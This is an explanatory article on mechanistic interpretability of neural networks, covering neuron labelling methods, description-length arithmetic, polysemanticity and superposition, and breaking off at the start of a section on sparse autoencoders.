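# Explaining neural networks neuron by neuron and circuit by circuit, and why the explanations do not stay short

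## What has to be explained, and how to measure the length of an explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a trained neural network does from its weights, the numbers that pass between its layers, and the connections among them. It is needed because engineers write only the architecture and the training procedure. These specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. The field took its present shape around 2020, when Chris Olah and colleagues began to treat a network as a set of meaningful features joined by algorithms that a person could follow.

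Researchers disagree about how much explanation is enough. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) sets the highest standard, a complete specification of the network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets a more practical one, under which people understand a network's decisions when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. An explanation can meet one standard without meeting the other, since a complete specification may be so long that nobody can predict anything from it, and a one-line rule may predict well but leave most of the computation undescribed.

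### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Such a model might, for example, have to continue the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, pieces from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that still serves as a standard specimen, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and in this sentence each of the six words is one token. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of learned numbers (768 of them in the smallest GPT-2). From then on it keeps one running vector for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. Every later part reads from it and adds its own result to it, so that after layer $\ell$ the stream is a plain sum:

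$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the initial vector, and the other terms are the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks in each layer up to $\ell$. Because these terms are added together, we can ask what a single part contributed. The sum leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that Barez and colleagues treat as close to a linear operation for a fixed input.

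Attention heads move information from one token position to another. At each position, a head computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys at that position and every earlier one to give each of those positions a weight, and the weights sum to one. The head then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the result by a matrix, and adds it to the stream at the query's position. A head can therefore bring information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", which helps the model distinguish the person from the country and from other people with that surname. In a later layer, another head can move the information assembled at "Jordan" to "of", where the model has to predict the next word.

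MLP layers (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron) process each position separately:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ expands the vector into a much longer row of numbers, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The matrix $W_2$ then brings the row back to the size of the stream. Each place in the long row is a neuron, and the number in it at a given token is the neuron's activation. With ReLU, a neuron measures how well the stream matches its input weights, and if the match passes a threshold, it adds a proportional amount of its fixed output vector to the stream. Five MLP layers of Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, hold about 50,000 neurons. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind located the lookup of athletes' sports in those five layers.

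After the last layer, the model turns the vector at "of" into one score for each vocabulary entry, then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. If training went well, "basketball" gets most of the probability.

Researchers test whether a part matters for this answer by ablating it, which means replacing its contribution with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on another input. If the probability of "basketball" falls sharply, the answer depended on that part. If nothing changes, either the answer did not depend on it or another part compensated for the loss.

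A neural network's architecture divides it into neurons, heads and layers. Sharkey and colleagues hold that the network's computation does not naturally divide along the same lines.

### Stored facts and inductive biases

A stored fact is an association that the model can recall but could not have inferred, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball. In Google DeepMind's example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers hardly helps a reader say which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. Real facts are seldom perfectly arbitrary, since a name can hint at a culture and a culture at a sport. The team found that the last token of an athlete's name alone predicts the sport somewhat better than base rates do. But the model is much more accurate than such hints allow, so it must have stored the rest.

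An inductive bias is a tendency to generalise to inputs absent from training in one way rather than another, when the training data allow both. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, give the example of a learner who hears that a blue triangle is a "blick" and may conclude that the word means a triangle or that it means a blue thing, since both fit. No finite amount of data removes this problem altogether. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) links it to the no-free-lunch theorem, which holds, loosely, that no learning algorithm beats another on average if any function could have produced the data. An algorithm that does well on some functions must therefore be biased towards them.

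McCoy and colleagues tested this on English questions. They trained networks to turn sentences like "The zebra does chuckle" into questions like "Does the zebra chuckle?", choosing examples that all fitted two rules. One rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules give different questions for "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". The main-verb rule gives the correct question, "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?", while the word-order rule gives "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" Since training contained no questions of this kind, the network's answer shows which rule it tends to follow.

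It matters a good deal whether a tendency belongs to a training set-up or to a trained model. A training set-up (an architecture, a dataset, an optimiser and its settings) has a tendency that shows only over many runs, while a trained model is the product of one run, with one set of weights. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of each of their architectures, which were recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. The copies differed only in their random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the examples. Replacing one type of recurrent unit (the LSTM) with another (the GRU), while keeping the same attention mechanism, raised the median share of test questions that began with the main verb's auxiliary from 0.05 to 0.78, which is a difference between set-ups. But the share also varied between models trained with the same set-up, ranging from 0.17 to 0.90 across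 the copies of one of the other architectures.

Transformers can split even more sharply. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained them from 50 seeds on similar tasks, and every run scored 100% on new sentences of the kind seen in training. When the training data mixed sentences that favour each rule, some runs never settled on either rule, and the rest ended near 100% or near 0% on the sentences that tell the rules apart. The bias of that set-up is therefore a set of probabilities over outcomes, but each settled model follows a definite rule, which one could hope to find in its weights. Finding it would explain that model, but not why another seed led to the other rule.

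*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* extends the term to a finished model in another sense. A foundation model, which is trained on broad data for later adaptation to many tasks, itself produces predictors when given data. The paper applies such a model to many small synthetic datasets and examines which functions it extrapolates to.

### Microscopic and macroscopic accounts

A network's weights, together with the operations that use them, already give one complete explanation of the network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) discuss the puzzle this creates in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* Fewer than 100 lines of code can define an image-recognition network, and students learn to understand those lines. The trained network has millions of weights, all open to inspection, but nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing at the weights.

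A list of weights is a microscopic description. A macroscopic description leaves out the individual parts and uses a few general quantities or rules. The standard example is a gas, such as the air in a bicycle pump. No one could list the position and velocity of every molecule, but pressure, volume and temperature are enough to predict what happens when someone pushes the handle. Tic-tac-toe is an example that uses rules. It has 255,168 possible games, but Lillicrap and Kording note that three rules are enough for unbeatable play.

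Google DeepMind's team applies the gas analogy to learning. A model generalises when it treats two inputs alike because they agree in the ways that matter, much as two gases at the same pressure and temperature behave alike whatever their molecules are doing. Memorised cases are like questions about a gas that can be answered only from the full list of its molecules. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that the analogy applies to brains, because brain cells, unlike gas atoms, are not interchangeable. More generally, they suspect that systems with human-level abilities have no short description.

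"It moves the first auxiliary" describes the question-forming network's behaviour at a macroscopic level. It is a mechanistic explanation only if it corresponds to something the network computes on the way to its answer.

### Counting bits

"Short" needs a unit if it is to settle anything. The usual choice comes from the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. In the two-part form that *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) sets out, the length of data $D$ under a model $M$ is $L(M) + L(D \mid M)$: the bits that state the model, plus the bits that state the data for someone who already has the model. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply the idea to explanations of networks. They picture a person who sends an explanation to a friend, and the friend has to reconstruct the network's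 activations to within an agreed tolerance. In general terms:

$$\text{description length} = \text{bits(explanation)} + \text{bits(corrections)}$$

The corrections are there to stop cheating. If only the explanation counted, an empty one would win.

Google DeepMind's team uses English plurals as an example of a task that is part rule and part memory. Suppose a model gives the correct plural of 1,500 nouns, of which 75 (5%) are exceptions like "child". The proposed explanation is "add s", and the sender and receiver both have the list of singulars.

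The receiver needs to know which nouns break the rule. In an efficient code, an event with probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. Marking a noun as regular therefore costs $-\log_2 0.95 \approx 0.074$ bits, and marking one as an exception costs $-\log_2 0.05 \approx 4.32$ bits. The average is

$$0.95 \times 0.074 + 0.05 \times 4.32 \approx 0.286 \text{ bits per noun,}$$

which comes to $1{,}500 \times 0.286 \approx 430$ bits for the whole list. This is a ceiling: a code that exploits the fact that there are exactly 75 exceptions gets by with about 425. (Numbering the nouns and listing the 75 numbers would take about 790 bits, because a list also spends bits on its order, which nobody needs.)

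The receiver also needs the irregular forms themselves, which take more bits. At six letters each and 4.7 bits a letter, 75 plurals take about 2,100 bits. The rule adds perhaps 25. The full account comes to roughly 2,600 bits, of which the rule takes about 1% and the exceptions nearly all the rest. A further rule, such as "-man" becomes "-men", shortens the account only if it removes more bits from the exceptions than it takes to state.

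Without a rule, the sender would have to write out all 1,500 plurals, which would take about 42,000 bits. The rule with its exceptions is about sixteen times shorter, and that ratio measures what the explanation achieved. The total length alone can mislead. Suppose the sender has to state which of three equally common sports each of 1,500 athletes plays, and the athletes' names give no clue. Each athlete takes $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, so the list takes about 2,400 bits, slightly less than the plural rule with its exceptions. But this is the length of the full written-out list, which no theory has shortened.

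Counting bits is also stricter than counting parts. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a network could in principle encode a whole body of text as a string of digits in a single weight. That network would be tiny if measured by its number of nonzero weights, but its description length would include every digit.

The same measure of length can help decide how finely to divide an explanation. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare three ways of describing GPT-2's activations. Sending all 768 numbers at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits per token. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, uses about 65 of its 25,000 features for each token. Each feature takes 7 bits for its strength and about 14.6 bits to identify it, for a total of 1,405 bits per token. The third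 way uses a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so a single feature is always enough. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this, but its own formula gives about 2,006. The paper appears to have multiplied two terms that the formula adds. The autoencoder's description is the shortest with either figure, though by a much smaller margin with the corrected one.

Even that margin overstates the autoencoder's advantage, because the autoencoder recovers only 93% of the variance in the activations, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, while the other two methods lose nothing. The count leaves out the bits needed to correct the remaining error. It also leaves out the dictionary, which contains about 19 million numbers (25,000 features of 768 numbers each). They omit the dictionary because it is sent only once, so it adds fewer bits per token as the number of tokens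 grows. That is reasonable for someone who wants to transmit activations, but someone who wants to read the explanation still has to get through 25,000 features.

Researchers also have not agreed on which description should be short. A sparse autoencoder gives short descriptions of activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split a model's weight matrices into small components and look for short descriptions of the parameters that each input needs. They acknowledge that this is a proxy for what they want, a short description of the computation itself, meaning the chain of nonlinear steps from input to output. They know of no principled, general-purpose way to measure how simple a component's computation is.

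### Three demands on an explanation

An explanation of a network should be short, be true to the computation the model performs, and account for a large share of the model's behaviour. Any one of these is easy to achieve. The full list of weights, for example, is exact and accounts for all of the model's behaviour, but it is too long to be useful as an explanation.

An explanation can match a model's outputs on the training data without describing how the model computes them. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an example in which each training input gets its own invented set of weights that reproduces the original model's output on that input, and all the other sets are declared irrelevant to it. This is a giant lookup table, which can be built without looking inside the model and is useless on new inputs. To exclude it, Bushnaq and colleagues require that the components an input does not need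 can be removed in any combination, not just all at once, without changing the output. If that holds, explanations of two different inputs can be merged into one that works for both, and in principle the merging can go on until it reaches the whole model.

Gaps in coverage are harder to notice. According to Barez and colleagues, an analyst typically identifies a computation that contributes to a behaviour but misses others that also contribute, and cannot easily tell whether what they have found is enough. Researchers can measure coverage for a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that supposedly carries out one behaviour, but even a perfect score applies only to that behaviour.

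The demands also trade off against each other gradually. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a single decomposition could supply descriptions at several resolutions, from a short, rough one with only the most important components to a long one that recovers the model's full performance. In the noun example, the short description is "add s", which gets 75 plurals wrong, and the long one adds about 2,500 bits of exceptions to that rule.

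## Describing single neurons

A neuron is the smallest part that a network's architecture defines, and the natural first step in describing one is to identify the inputs that strongly activate it. Researchers first did this with image models, where a person can quickly see what a set of pictures has in common, and later applied the methods to text.

### Looking at the strongest inputs

The simplest procedure is to run the model over a large collection of inputs, record the neuron's activation on each, and look at the inputs with the highest values. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research laboratory Transluce did this for every MLP neuron of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's open eight-billion-parameter model. They combined chatbot conversations with 10 billion tokens of web text and cut both into short excerpts. Because a neuron has one activation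 per token, they ranked excerpts by the highest activation in each. For one neuron, the top excerpts included a request for a Python function used in reinforcement learning, advice on tuning Q-learning, and a summary of an off-policy algorithm, which suggest that the neuron responds to text about reinforcement learning.

Llama's neurons are slightly more complicated than the ones in the MLP formula above. Each neuron reads the residual stream $h$ with two weight vectors and multiplies the results:

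$$a = \text{SiLU}(w_1 \cdot h)\,(w_2 \cdot h)$$

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The second factor can be negative, which means the activation can be too, so each neuron needs two lists of examples, one for each end of its range. The two ends are sometimes related. One of Llama's neurons has strongly negative activations on Portland and Puget Sound, and strongly positive ones on phrases like "east coast".

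Top examples show what was present when the neuron fired, but not which part of it mattered. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, give the case of a neuron whose top photographs show baseballs. It might detect baseballs, or it might detect stripes. Their method synthesises an input instead of searching for one. It starts from random noise, calculates how a slight change to each pixel would alter the activation, moves all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it, and repeats. The result approximates

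$$x^* = \arg\max_x \,\big[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\big]$$

where $a(x)$ is the neuron's activation on image $x$, $R$ is a penalty on images that look unnatural, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the process tends to end in fine-grained static that excites the neuron and means nothing to a person. So the picture depends partly on the neuron and partly on the researcher's choice of $R$.

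The method does not carry over directly to text, because no word lies one-hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". Instead, a language model can search for texts that make a neuron fire strongly. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model, for the American start-up Goodfire. Working from a short description of a neuron, their system wrote texts that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is decent evidence that the description captured something the neuron responds to, since a description that fitted the top examples by accident would be little help in writing texts that beat them.

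### Matching neurons to labelled concepts

Both methods leave a person to name what they see. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced that judgement with a calculation in *Network Dissection*. They used a collection of images in which people had already outlined objects, parts, materials and colours, pixel by pixel. A neuron in a convolutional image model has an activation at each location in the image, so it too can mark out a region. The procedure chooses a threshold that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of locations across the whole collection, and keeps the locations above it. It then compares this region $M$ with the outlined region $L_c$ for each concept $c$:

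$$\text{IoU}_c = \frac{\sum_x |M(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

This overlap score (intersection over union) is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one of them, with both counts summed over all images $x$. Suppose a neuron's region contains 400 pixels, the region people have marked as "lamp" contains 500, and 100 pixels are in both. The score is $100/800 = 0.125$. The neuron takes the name of its highest-scoring concept if that score exceeds 0.04.

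That is a lenient threshold. If the neuron's region and the lamps cover equal areas, a score of 0.04 requires only about 8% of each to overlap. A "lamp detector" can therefore miss most of every lamp and respond mostly to other things. The method also has a fixed vocabulary, so it cannot identify anything that nobody outlined.

### Having a language model write the label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, removed the fixed vocabulary. They gave GPT-4 some excerpts along with a neuron's activation on each token, and asked for a short description of what the neuron fires on. The harder problem was to decide whether the description was any good. For this they used a second model, the simulator, which sees the description and a new excerpt but not the neuron. It has to guess the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10.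 If $p_t(k)$ is the probability it gives to the answer $k$ at token $t$, the simulated activation is the average

$$s_t = \sum_{k=0}^{10} k\,p_t(k)$$

so a simulator that puts 70% on 8 and 30% on 0 predicts 5.6. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations $a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)(a_t-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}}$$

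A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activation, and a score of 0 means they have no linear relationship to it.

The team labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, and most of the labels were poor. Choi and colleagues report that the average score was 0.151, and in most layers the most common scores were close to 0. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so a label scoring 0.151 accounts for about 2% of the variation in its neuron's activation on the test excerpts. In its announcement of the same name, OpenAI listed some ways to raise the scores, such as asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and then having it revise the description. OpenAI also conceded that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those of humans.

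Transluce's improvement a year later came largely from making many guesses and keeping the best. For each end of each neuron, a language model wrote 25 candidate descriptions from 10 to 20 top excerpts, and a simulator scored them on 20 fresh top excerpts and five random ones. The random excerpts penalise vague descriptions, which would lead the simulator to predict firing everywhere. Having several candidates helped with one neuron in the last layer. One guess was that it fires on "mentions of stability, reliability", which might have seemed plausible to a reader who saw no other guess, but it scored only 0.08. Another guess, that the neuron fires on word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86.

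On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61 and a human expert's averaged 0.55. This doesn't quite show that the machine is better at describing neurons, because the expert, one of the paper's authors, wrote about three descriptions per neuron, in 3.6 minutes, while the machine had 25 tries. The simulator had also been trained on machine-written descriptions. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a general-purpose model as simulator, and the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. The machine kept a small lead, but both scores dropped by more than a third even though the neurons and descriptions were the same. The 0.61 therefore depends partly on the choice of simulator. It also isn't directly comparable with the 0.151 for GPT-2 XL, which is a different model and was tested on excerpts from different text.

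### Neurons with several meanings

A single label can fail to describe a neuron because the neuron responds to several different things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, now argues that cat faces and car fronts share a V shape and that researchers misread this neuron.

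One response is to give a neuron several labels. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) has a language model draft a deliberately overinclusive description from the top excerpts, then break it into single conditions that an experiment could refute. An algorithm groups conditions with similar meanings, and each group becomes a separate description. The system then rewrites each description over about five rounds, using the simulation score as feedback, which raises the score by 0.05 to 0.10. In the layers examined, neurons had an average of 2.2 to 2.5 meanings in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, and 4.5 to 5.5 in Llama-3.1-8B.

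The final scores range from 0.39 to 0.66. They are hard to compare with Transluce's because each description has to explain only its own group of excerpts, whereas a Transluce label has to explain everything at one end of the neuron. The number of meanings also depends partly on the procedure. The groups come from conditions that a language model wrote, so a model that writes narrower conditions could find more meanings in the same neuron.

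Tigges and colleagues instead group a neuron's firings by which earlier neurons drove them and how later neurons used the result. Firings with similar connections count as the same "mode", even if the texts are about unrelated subjects. Most neurons in their Qwen model have either one mode or one that has overwhelmingly more effect than the rest, though they say some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Their finding is compatible with *NeuronScope*'s, since the models differ and *NeuronScope* sorts texts by subject rather than sorting firings by the computation around them. But it suggests that some of the variety in a neuron's top excerpts disappears when one looks at what the network is doing with them.

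The share of neurons that count as interpretable depends heavily on the definition. OpenAI's 2023 project found about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, according to Cammarata, who started the project. The Hindustan Times reports in *AI models may not be so opaque after all* that he has since re-examined the same model with modern AI tools and judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so chance cannot explain the gap. The model's weights have not changed since 2019, but the tools and the criterion have. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, IBTimes UK reports in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the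 Researcher*.

### Labels that fit only the examples

Even when a neuron's top examples share a clear pattern, the neuron may be doing something else. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed this in an early Google language model by collecting the same neuron's top sentences from several different bodies of text. Each collection suggested a clear and simple pattern, but the patterns disagreed. A researcher who used only one collection would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Any one corpus contains only a narrow slice of possible English sentences, so its top sentences can share a property that the neuron does not specifically track.

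Testing a label on new excerpts from the same corpus does not remove this risk, because the new excerpts have the same gaps. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises the issue of which text to use in reply to Goodfire's results. Interpretability research began partly in the hope of predicting what models do in unexpected situations, which are the ones an ordinary corpus represents worst.

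Top examples also leave out weak activations. Choi and colleagues found that a behaviour sometimes depended on neurons whose activations were well below the top of their range, where the descriptions might not apply. The Goodfire team used ablation to test how much this matters in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks (the "experts"). When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in these blocks on each pass, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. This supports their decision to concentrate on strong activations, at least for ordinary text, though an average can hide a large effect on a rare input.

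Their figure for how well descriptions predict firing needs similar care. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy "vs random text" whether the neuron would fire in a passage. Random text is an easy contrast because it seldom has much to do with the description. If the neuron is for Colorado, the judge can rule out a random recipe without knowing whether the neuron also fires on Utah. Transluce's pilot users found that they needed labels that correctly identify closely related passages where the neuron doesn't fire, which is harder.

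Base rates matter here too. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of every 1,000, and the judge misclassifies 5% of the passages where it does and 5% of those where it doesn't. Out of 1,000 passages, the judge will nearly always flag the one real case, along with about 50 others. Although the judge is 95% accurate, about 98% of the passages it flags are false alarms. These numbers are invented, but many neurons fire strongly only on rare subjects, so the same arithmetic will often apply.

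The team's second test is more informative about the model than correlation because it gives more weight to errors that affect the model's output. They ablated a neuron, measured the damage, and then put back activations that a model had simulated token by token from the description alone. Where the neuron fires strongly, this reversed 73% of the damage they estimated was reversible. The test involves ablating only a single neuron, though, and errors might accumulate if simulated activations replaced those of a whole layer.

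### What the neuron does when it fires

All the labels so far describe when a neuron fires. Such a label can be correct without mentioning what the neuron then adds to the residual stream.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel, John. In both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the token "John", although the inputs seem unrelated. Transluce's label for the neuron does not mention John. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Descriptions of a neuron's outputs may therefore be simpler than descriptions of its inputs, and sometimes the output explains why the inputs belong together.

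Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the GPT-4 labels for GPT-2 XL as both observational and causal claims. As an observation, a label means that the neuron fires on all the texts that refer to a concept and on no others. The neuron can miss some of those texts or fire on others, and a simulation score doesn't separate the two errors. The causal reading is that the model uses the neuron to handle the concept, so changing the neuron's activation should change the model's behaviour with respect to that concept. Even the labels in which GPT-4 had the most confidence had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts.

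Experiments on image classifiers had already shown that a neuron can have a clear preference without being important. Morcos and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each neuron prefers one class of image:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average activation on all the other classes. A neuron that fires only for cats scores 1, and one that fires equally for every class scores 0. They then ablated neurons and measured how much accuracy the network lost. Selectivity poorly predicted the drop in accuracy. Easily labelled "cat neurons" were no more necessary than neurons that weren't clearly selective for any class.

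Ablating neurons in a trained network cannot show whether selective neurons were needed during training. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) addressed this in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* by adding a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises selectivity. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy. The penalty reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 in one network trained on small photographs, with no loss of accuracy, and raised accuracy by about two percentage points in another network trained on a harder dataset.

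These results concern only a neuron's preference for particular classes. A neuron that detects curves is easy to describe but has low selectivity because it fires for many classes, so the results do not show that describable neurons in general are unimportant. They do show that even if a neuron clearly stands for cats, the network may not rely on it to recognise cats. Testing whether it does requires an ablation.

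### How long the labels are together

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 in all. At 30 words per neuron, a full set of descriptions would be about 13.8 million words. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take more than 900 hours, or about 23 working weeks.

Thirty words is a reasonable allowance for each description. Transluce reports 595 million tokens of output for 25 candidate descriptions at each end of each neuron's activation range, or about 26 tokens per description. Keeping two descriptions per neuron, one for each end, would leave about 24 million tokens. If every neuron needed five 30-word descriptions, roughly the number *NeuronScope* found for this family of models, the total would be 69 million words. Describing what each neuron adds to the residual stream would add to that total.

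Each label is still much shorter than the weights it describes. One of these neurons has three vectors of 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits a number is about 197,000 bits. Two labels of 26 tokens take fewer than 1,000 bits. But description length also includes the corrections, and here the labels do badly. A label that scores 0.61 accounts for 37% of the variation in its neuron's activations. If activations followed a bell curve, a prediction with correlation $r$ would save

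$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 - r^2)$$

bits on each activation, which for $r = 0.61$ is about 0.34 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues allowed 7 bits for each number in GPT-2's activations. At that precision, the label would save about 5% of the cost of stating what the neuron did, and to save half it would need a score above 0.99. Real activations do not follow a bell curve, since most are close to zero and a few are large, so this is only a rough guide. It does show how far a label can be from replacing the neuron while still telling a reader something true about it.

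The 13.8 million words also leave out how the neurons interact. About 102 billion pairs of neurons in different layers of this model could interact through the residual stream. Choi and colleagues say their descriptions cover "the what, not the how", and they found that users could not use the labels until software had clustered them.

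## Choosing the unit: neurons, learned features or parameter components

Labelling every neuron makes sense only if neurons are the right things to label. If a network spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many concepts, even perfect labels describe the wrong parts. Researchers have tried two other units: features that a second network learns from the activations, and components that divide up the weights. In 2026, some of them argued that the neuron had been the right unit all along.

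### Why features might overlap

The main argument against neurons is superposition, the representation of more features than there are dimensions. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained a toy model to find out when this happens. Its input is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. A feature is zero when it is absent, which is most of the time, and has a strength between 0 and 1 when it is present. The model squeezes this list into $m$ dimensions, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, and then tries to rebuild it:

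$$z = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top} z + b)$$

Training minimises the squared error, with a weight $I_i$ for how important each feature is:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Each feature $i$ has its own column $W_i$ of the matrix, which is its direction in the smaller space. Writing out a single output shows what goes wrong when directions overlap:

$$x'_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\|W_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\,x_j + b_i\Big)$$

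The sum in the middle is interference from the other features. It disappears if all the directions are perpendicular, but $m$ dimensions allow at most $m$ perpendicular directions.

Suppose two equally important features have to share one dimension. Let $W = (1, -1)$ and $b = 0$, so that the features point in opposite directions. If only the first feature is present, with strength 0.8, then $z = 0.8$ and the outputs are 0.8 and $\text{ReLU}(-0.8) = 0$, which match the inputs. The model makes mistakes only when both features are present. With strengths of 0.8 and 0.5, $z$ is 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0, so the squared error is $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$.

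The alternative is to give the whole dimension to one feature and always output the average for the other. If each feature is present independently with probability $p$, with strength uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average squared error is $p^2/3$ for sharing and $p/3 - p^2/4$ for dropping a feature.

| Chance that each feature is present | Average error if they share | Average error if one is dropped |
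|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| 50% | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 10% | 0.0033 | 0.031 |
| 1% | 0.00003 | 0.0033 |

Sharing is better whenever $p$ is below $4/7$, and for rare features it is better by a factor of about 100. A collision happens only when two rare events occur at once, so the error from collisions falls with the square of $p$, while the error from ignoring a feature falls only in proportion to $p$.

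With more dimensions, the directions settle into regular shapes. Five features in two dimensions can form a pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbours, so a feature at full strength adds $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$ to each neighbour's output. The two features farther away get $-0.81$, which the ReLU turns into zero. A negative bias can remove the 0.31 as well, though it also distorts weak signals.

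A real model has far more room. Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in it typically overlap by $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$. Even 100 other features at full strength would typically add interference of only about 0.16. The stream can therefore hold many more than 4,096 features, as long as few are present at once.

The Anthropic team found that as they made features rarer, the toy model switched abruptly from dropping features to overlapping them. They thought it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks.

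Superposition would make neurons polysemantic, but a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition. The research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways a neuron can become polysemantic. The simplest is a rotation. Suppose a network has two neurons and represents two features along the directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. The first neuron responds to both features, but the features don't interfere with each other because their directions are perpendicular. There are no more features than neurons, so changing the axes is enough to separate them.

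Language models seem to contain both neurons with one meaning and neurons with several. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) found clean examples of single-meaning neurons and of superposition using sparse probing, which trains a classifier to detect a feature from only a few neurons at a time. A probe can show that a feature is detectable from a combination of neurons, but not that the model's later layers use the same combination. Much of the later dispute is about whether they do.

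### Training a second network to find the features

If a layer's activations are a sum of a few overlapping features, we might recover the features by looking for a large dictionary of directions in which each activation vector needs only a few entries. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this. It takes an activation vector $x$, computes a strength for each feature in the dictionary, and rebuilds $x$ from those strengths:

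$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, usually held at length 1. In the original design, training minimises

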